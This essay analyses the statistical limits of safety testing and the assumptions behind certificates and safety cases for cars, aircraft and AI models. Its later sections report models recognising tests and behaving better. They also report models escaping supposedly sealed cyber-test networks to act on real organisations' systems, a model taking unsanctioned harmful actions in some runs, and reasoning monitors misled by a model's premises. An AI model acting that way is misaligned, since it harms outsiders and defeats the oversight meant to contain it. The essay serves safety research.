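*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same bound to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was lower, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3/(1.09 × 10^−8)) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring a death rate of this size to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

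Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive enough miles before release. Waymo has since nearly reached the first figure by running a taxi service, whose cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Much of the evidence therefore came after the public had begun to bear the risk.

Even so, Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. A single death would raise the required distance from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Serious injuries are more common, so the evidence on them is much stronger. Over 220 million miles, Waymo's cars had about three crashes involving serious injury or death, compared with about 50 expected for human drivers in the same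 areas.

### New kinds of failure

After a system has failed, testers can estimate how often it will fail in a way they haven't seen before. They divide the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of trials. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. Good published it in 1953, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025).

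If 30 kinds of failure have each appeared once in 10,000 runs, the estimated chance that the next run will show a new kind is 30/10,000, or 0.3 percent.

To see why this works, suppose one of the 10,000 runs is removed at random. Its kind of failure is absent from the other 9,999 only if that kind appeared exactly once, which is true of 30 runs. *Forking* (2026) gives the exact version. If kind i has probability p_i, the chance that the next run after n runs shows a new kind is the sum of all the p_i(1 − p_i)^n. That equals the expected number of kinds seen exactly once in n + 1 runs, divided by n + 1.

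The estimate comes with only a weak general guarantee. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the error is at most

1/N + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/N)

with a probability of at least 1 − γ, where N is the number of trials. For 10,000 runs and 95 percent, that is 5.1 percentage points, 17 times the estimate itself. The usual error is much smaller, since a count of 30 typically varies by only five or six between sets of runs. But the answer also depends on what counts as a kind. Testers who sort crashes by error message will find fewer kinds than testers who sort them by the faulty line of code, just as Ariane's overflow was either a known kind of error or a new one.

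Böhme brought the method to software testing in *STADS* (2018), which treats program behaviours as species and a tester as an ecologist cataloguing them. A behaviour can be a failure or just a part of the program that an input reaches. If a fuzzing campaign has found no errors, the first error would be a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the Good-Turing estimate is therefore an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error. This bound can be loose. After 10,000 runs without an error, with 30 species seen exactly once, it gives 0.3 percent, while the 3/n bound gives 0.03 percent. The Good-Turing estimate's advantage is that testers can see whether a campaign is still discovering much and extrapolate what a longer one would find.

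Researchers have begun to apply the estimate to AI systems, though mostly to data rather than to kinds of failure. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends it to estimate how much of a system's use will fall in conditions where the system has too few examples, so that it can decline to answer in those conditions. *Forking* used a version of the estimate to predict how often a familiar stretch of text would continue in a new way. The predictions followed the observed pattern closely but were too low.

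### Forecasting what a language model will do

A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so even a query it usually refuses may have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They measure it for a few hundred queries and extrapolate to estimate the highest probability among many thousands.

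Their extrapolation uses a result from the statistics of extremes. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample approximately follow one of three known distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that theirs follow the Gumbel distribution. If so, the negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the invented example below, that factor is one half, so the exponents are 8, 4, 2 and 1.

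| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−8 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10^−4 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10^−2 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−1 | Forecast |

A developer who tested only 1,000 queries would probably see no harmful answer, but could forecast that a larger set would contain a query that produces one about one time in ten.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Across all test sizes, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average. They were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a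 model look safer than it is.

Most of these figures concern the probability of one fixed harmful text, which takes little computation to calculate. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key term, the highest probabilities followed the assumed pattern in many cases but not all. The method correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether at least one query would succeed more than half the time. Its forecasts were also accurate in an experiment on power-seeking and similar behaviour, but that experiment used artificial multiple-choice questions.

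OpenAI's researchers took a more direct approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took past conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, had the new model write the next reply, and checked the replies for misbehaviour. After release, they could compare the predicted rates with the real ones. For GPT-5.4, they report that the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92 percent of the time for types of misbehaviour whose real rate had changed at least 1.5-fold. Standard benchmarks were right 54 percent of the time, according to AlgeriaTech, which is barely better than chance. However, predicting the direction of a change is much easier than predicting the rate itself.

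AlgeriaTech also reports that the method, which replayed 1.3 million conversations, found a new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.1 that traditional tests had missed. Of these results, this comes closest to finding an unlisted hazard. But The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) puts the method's limit at one occurrence in 200,000 messages. A behaviour that rare would occur 5,000 times a day in a service that handles a billion messages daily.

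Other researchers are trying to measure rarer events without running more tests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found queries that produced a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. Its method steers the model to make harmful answers more common and then corrects for the steering. For example, if steering makes each harmful answer 1,000 times more likely and one steered answer in ten is harmful, the original rate is one in 10,000. Such estimates can still be biased. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found that one approach overestimates rare events because it treats a model's internal signals as independent when they are not.

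### When the tests do not resemble use

All these methods assume that testers sample from the conditions the system will meet. If they don't, more tests may not help. Suppose a system has passed a million tests, so the 3/n bound is three failures per million uses. If 0.1 percent of its real use falls in conditions the tests left out, and it always fails there, it will fail at least 1,000 times per million uses. To rely on the bound, the developer would have to know that fewer than about three uses in a million fall in untested conditions, which is as hard to establish as the failure rate itself.

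Ariane 5 is an extreme case of this distribution shift, because the inertial unit's good record came from flights on Ariane 4's trajectory. Waymo's crash record likewise comes from a few cities with hardly any snow, and the comparison leaves out motorways. The comparison also counts only crashes, so it omits a car that stalls in a blackout unless something hits it.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimates varied substantially with the set of prompts as well as the model.

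An attacker deliberately breaks the assumption that inputs in use will resemble those in testing. If one question in a billion makes a model misbehave, ordinary users will rarely ask it, but an attacker who finds it can ask it every time. Researchers found KataGo's weakness only when they trained a program to beat it. Jones and colleagues' forecasts cover attackers who send many prepared queries, but not attackers who learn from the model's answers.

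An update creates a new system, so strictly speaking the count of clean tests starts again. Waymo combines the mileage of all its software versions because splitting it would weaken the statistics. That is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect on safety, but it gives little assurance about the latest version, which Waymo assesses separately before release. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fitted trends to 51 months of Waymo's test data, during which the software kept changing, but recommended such trends only as an aid to planning tests. OpenAI's replays test the new model, but on conversations that people had with the old one, and people may ask a more capable model for different things. Replays are hardest when the model uses tools, because researchers have to reconstruct the files or websites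 it was working with.

A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Suppose it recognises 90 percent of 10,000 tests and behaves well in all of those, regardless of how it would behave in real use. Then only the other 1,000 count as evidence, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, even if those 1,000 are otherwise typical of real use. OpenAI's researchers found that models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in replayed conversations as in real use, unlike in traditional tests. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't obtain such conversations, but its researchers found public chat collections useful as a starting point, though not a full substitute.

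### Adding what engineers already know

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how it was built, how similar systems performed or which of its properties have been proved. They can use Bayesian statistics to express this knowledge as a prior probability for each possible failure rate, then update those probabilities with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini showed that testing adds little to confidence that a system is very reliable. If a system runs for t₀ hours without a failure, an observer with no prior opinion should give a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to another t hours without one. The chance of a second failure-free run as long as the first is therefore only 50 percent. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of a million more is about 0.1 percent. An observer who gives even odds to a million failure-free hours after such a short test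 must have thought them almost as likely before it.

A company's good record is limited evidence that its next product will meet its safety target. If its last ten products all met theirs, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one a chance of 11/12, or 92 percent, assuming it resembles the others.

A wrong prior can make the result far too optimistic, and few engineers could state a probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial claim, such as "the failure rate is below g with probability θ". *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the method then uses whichever prior consistent with that claim gives the least favourable result.

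The worst case is easy to find if the target p is above g and no test has failed. All the favourable probability sits exactly at g, and all the rest sits just above p, where a dangerous system is most likely to survive the tests. The confidence that the target is met after n miles is then

θe^(−gn) / (θe^(−gn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

The table applies this to a car whose target is the human death rate. The engineers claim beforehand that the car's rate is at most a tenth of that.

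| Prior confidence in the claim | Miles without a death for 95% confidence in the target |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | 0 |

With a prior confidence of 50 percent, the method requires more miles than Kalra and Paddock calculated. At 90 percent, it requires about a quarter as many, which fits the conclusion of *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) that strong prior confidence could make the testing feasible. At 95 percent, the result depends entirely on whether the engineers can justify their prior confidence.

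A prior can also include some probability that the software has no faults. If a proof and other evidence made engineers 90 percent sure of this, the chance of a software failure over a fleet's lifetime would be at most 10 percent. That matches the figure for 1,000 aircraft under the billion-hour requirement, without a billion hours of testing. But the remaining 10 percent has to cover the chance that the specification is wrong as well as the chance that the proof is wrong.

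Developers can also release a system gradually. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a fleet that has driven 10 million miles without a serious failure has a 91 percent chance of driving another million without one, so each stage of the release can justify a slightly larger one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) credits Bishop and colleagues with formalizing this approach for self-driving cars, under the name "confidence bootstrapping".

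### A one-in-a-million hazard

Suppose a language model has a harmful behaviour that nobody has listed and that occurs in one conversation in a million. Suppose also that the tests match real use and that reviewers would recognise the behaviour if they saw it.

| Method | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| 3/n bound, 10,000 clean conversations | Failures of all kinds together occur in less than 0.03% of conversations | Whether this hazard exists; the tests had a 1% chance of showing it |
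| Good-Turing, 10,000 conversations | Roughly how often new kinds of behaviour will appear | What they will be, or how harmful |
| Jones and colleagues' forecasts | How the risk grows with the number of queries, once someone has defined the behaviour | Anything about a behaviour nobody has thought to measure |
| Replay of 1.3 million conversations | An actual example, with a probability of 73% | The rate, from only one or two examples |
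| Conservative Bayesian inference | How much confidence the tests and earlier evidence justify together | Whether the earlier evidence took this hazard into account |

If the service handles a billion conversations a day, the behaviour will occur about 1,000 times on the first day. Monitoring could reveal it within hours of release, but only after it had reached users.

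## What do today's certificates and safety cases for AI assume?

Someone has to decide whether to release a system before monitoring can reveal the behaviours that tests missed. Regulators usually base this decision on a certificate, which records that a system meets a set of requirements. AI companies have also begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Neither a certificate nor a safety case can list every hazard, so each depends on assumptions about the hazards it leaves out.

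### Certifying against a list

Traditional certification starts with a list of hazards. Aviation engineers ask how each function of an aircraft could fail and rate how bad each failure would be. The rating determines the requirements. A failure that could destroy the aircraft must be extremely rare, and the software behind that function needs the most thorough checks. Software needs less checking if its failure would only give the crew more work. The manufacturer then shows through analysis and tests that the aircraft meets each requirement.

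No requirement covers an unlisted hazard, so nobody has to test for it. The aircraft can pass every check with the hazard still there, much as Ariane 5's inertial units met their specification.

A safety assessment can also list a hazard but underrate it because of a wrong assumption. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after false readings from a single sensor on each plane led a flight-control function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had listed unintended activation of MCAS as a hazard but assumed that pilots would recognise and correct it. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without simulating the sensor failure, so the test pilots never faced the alarms that the failure sets off in a real cockpit.

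### How four schemes treat unlisted hazards

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. For example, a camera system may work as designed and still fail to make out a white lorry against a bright sky. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios through wide-ranging driving and simulation, add any they find to the known ones, and must then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. This argument takes unlisted hazards into account, but it relies on an estimate of the remaining risk, which has all the statistical limits of testing.

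UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products written mainly by Philip Koopman, requires a safety case. It lists many things to consider, but its main protection against surprises is a set of indicators, each tied to a claim, that engineers keep measuring after release. Suppose a company claims that its cars lose track of a pedestrian at most once in 10,000 hours. If that happens three times in the first 1,000 hours, the claim is almost certainly false, even if nobody was hurt and nobody knows the cause.

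The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed guidance for machine learning in aircraft. Applicants describe the conditions in which a model will operate, show that the training data cover them, and monitor whether inputs in flight stay within them. But someone has to choose which conditions to describe. A model that recognises runways may have training data for every listed combination of brightness, visibility and approach angle, but none for a new style of temporary runway marking. The monitor doesn't flag the marking, because all three quantities are within their normal ranges.

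The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 9 requires providers to analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks", which leaves out risks that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Providers must also take account of risks discovered once a system is in use. Article 15 requires robustness without limiting the duty to foreseeable risks, but it sets no measurable level of robustness. Cars and aircraft mostly stay under their own safety laws.

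| Scheme | Operative words | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | "absence of unreasonable risk" | Voluntary standard, published in 2022 |
| UL 4600 | "a compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" | Voluntary standard, third edition published in 2023 |
| EASA's work on machine learning | "sufficient generalisation and robustness" | Guidance from 2024; EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 |
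| EU AI Act, Article 15 | "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" | Law, but the duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 and August 2028 |

The AI Act's later dates come from an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, according to *The National Law Review*. The first date applies to listed uses such as recruitment, and the second to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts. Until the relevant date, a provider of such a system has no duty under Article 15 to make it robust.

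Large general-purpose models come under separate rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models covered by the AI Act's "systemic risk" provisions or by California's frontier AI law. It includes models that OpenAI has released to the public, but it includes those used only inside the company just in some cases, when the risk is that they circumvent oversight.

### A small safety case

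*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. If a hospital wanted a language model to sort referral letters into urgent and routine, the scope would be that hospital's letters and the objective would be to avoid delaying urgent patients.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model files fewer than 1 in 1,000 urgent letters as routine |
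| Evidence | It sorted 5,000 past urgent letters without a mistake |
| Assumption | Next year's letters will resemble the past ones |
| Doubt that would defeat the claim | A clinic adopts a new form with the urgency marked on a page that the model doesn't read |

The evidence is strong if the assumption holds. 5,000 tests without an error put the error rate below 0.06 percent with 95 percent confidence, by the 3/n bound. But the test results, though still correct, don't support the hospital's claim if 2 percent of urgent letters arrive on the new form and the model misfiles all of them. The error rate is then at least 20 in 1,000, twenty times what the hospital claimed.

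Once the hospital has written the assumption down, it could ask clinics to announce new forms, or have a clerk read every letter in an unfamiliar format. Using a clerk relies on a new assumption, that the software can tell when a format is unfamiliar. The hospital can test that assumption more easily than it can predict every form a clinic might adopt.

### Do safety cases encourage wishful thinking?

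The safety engineer Nancy Leveson of MIT argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers assume the system is unsafe and search for ways it could cause an accident.

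Her concern fits the loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and killed 14 people. The Nimrod had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful one would have revealed the fire risk in time. The people who prepared the actual safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

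Defenders reply that a good safety case makes the author's assumptions easier to challenge, whereas a plain report of the hospital's tests might never mention the format of the letters. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the Assurance 2.0 method, want authors to search for doubts that could defeat their argument and record how they resolved each one. Under this approach, a reviewer should be suspicious of a case that records no doubts.

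There is little experimental evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents, so the dispute between Leveson and defenders of safety cases remains unsettled. Both sides agree that someone has to try to prove the system unsafe. A company trying to meet a release date has little reason to do this thoroughly, and a reviewer who sees only the finished argument may not know where to look for flaws.

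### What OpenAI has introduced

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI treats full safety cases as a distant goal and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

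OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes the company's current practices. OpenAI has introduced safety cases, and a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release. The company trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

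Testing the containment continually is better than assuming that it holds, but a more capable successor may find gaps that today's models miss. The 35 seconds also don't include the time taken to notice a problem. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. That shortens the delay for a hazard OpenAI has already listed, but if no monitor looks for a behaviour, someone still has to notice it and order the stop.

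### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

Anthropic publishes a similar argument for its own models in the part of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The argument consists of eight claims, some about known problems and others about problems Anthropic may have missed. One claim is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the list of ways things could go wrong is complete enough.

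Anthropic argues that a severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. Together, these arguments provide weaker evidence than their number suggests if they can be wrong for the same reason, for instance because models recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

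Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

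They were far more critical of the argument itself. They called it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples the company had left out of the public version.

The conclusion that "the risk is low" is weaker than it may sound. If it depends on the model being unable to do much harm, it no longer holds for a more capable model, and Anthropic warns that abilities may change suddenly as models grow.

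The review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review gives some support to both sides of the dispute about safety cases. Because the argument was written down, outsiders could see that its conclusion was plausible but inadequately supported. However, its author had judged the support sufficient.

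### Tests that were not sealed

AI companies measure their models' hacking ability by giving them practice targets on a simulated network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that models had left such tests and gained access to the real systems of three organisations. A fourth case came to light later. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. All the tests were the work of one outside partner.

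The safety argument for such a test is that it can't harm outsiders because the network is sealed. On that basis, testers ran the models without their usual safeguards against hacking, which is standard practice when measuring a model's full ability. So when the network turned out not to be sealed, the next layer of protection was already off. Trying to reach an outside address before each run would probably have revealed the open connection. Like the test that would have exposed Ariane's overflow, this check didn't require knowing what would happen next.

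At first Anthropic saw the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the network as simulated. After closer study it attributed them partly to the models, which had tended to discount evidence that the network was real and had pursued their task recklessly. Its tests before release had not shown misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never run an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the network was real and had no solution within the permitted area.

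The false assumption could also cause a second safeguard to fail. Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably. But monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious case, because they relied on its claim that the network was simulated. A monitor that accepts the model's premises can fail for the same reason as the model.

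Better isolation would have prevented these four incidents, but such tests can also fail in other ways. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes tests in which its models circumvented the controls meant to isolate them and compromised another company's systems. The UK's AI Security Institute ran tests in which it deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. A tester who allows a connection has to assume that the model will stay within its task, and that assumption failed in those nine runs.

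Anthropic then built a simulated version of its most serious incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of trials, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 percent. The newer models acted only after stating that the setting was simulated, which in this case was true, so it is uncertain how often they would do the same on a real network. Anthropic has added such exercises to its pre-release tests and expects other gaps remain.

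### Approval with conditions

Since no argument made before release can cover every hazard, approval can come with conditions that limit the harm or trigger a review of the decision. The simplest condition is a small initial release, as with staged software updates. If a model gives one harmful answer in a million conversations, a trial limited to 10,000 conversations a day produces about one harmful answer every 100 days. But a month-long trial would probably end without one, and the developer might take that as evidence of safety.

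Monitoring works better if it covers the assumptions as well as the harm. The hospital can count letters in unfamiliar formats long before a delay harms a patient, and a testing team can check that its network is still sealed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out changes of this kind after the incidents, including closer monitoring, hardened test environments, and requirements for outside partners before they run unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

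Reporting incidents lets other companies check for the same fault, but only after somebody has found it. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it in August. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the relevant ones. It then searched roughly 481 million and found no other cases as severe. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million of these transcripts for review by a Claude model, which may share some blind spots with the models whose work it was reviewing. The AI Act will require providers to report serious incidents with high-risk systems within 15 days at most, but the period starts only once they become aware of an incident.

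Under the AI Act, a certificate from an outside body also expires, after at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. Most providers of AI for the listed uses assess themselves, so they have no outside certificate. Even four years is a long time for software that may change every few weeks. METR (2026) argues for assessing a whole company periodically, which it considers much more promising for misalignment than reviewing one model at its public release. A periodic review can include models that a company uses only internally, which a review tied to release may miss.

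A regulator may need to act before a certificate expires. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had just thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but not when a person is under the car. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. It could do this without proving that the whole design was defective, because the permits were conditional on safety. Regulators need good information to use this power well, and the department also accused Cruise of initially withholding part of the video, which Cruise denied.

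Embedded assessors are meant to improve that information. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require redactions. OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, including METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Embedded assessors can examine the monitoring and talk to the people who run it, whereas Jurkovic and colleagues had only a report to work from.

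Better access has already led to a somewhat different assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive internal data, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated AI research. The review appeared on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it covers. An earlier review, of part of the company's February report, had also influenced what Anthropic published. METR (2026) expected the public version of that report to change as its updated review had anticipated.

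Outsiders still can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered, but readers have to trust its judgement. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has more than one plausible interpretation.

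The researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because they make few standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and a model may have learned to do well on the existing tests. An assessor inside the company can confirm that it ran its tests and followed its procedures, but access alone can't settle the scientific question of whether those tests would have revealed the danger.
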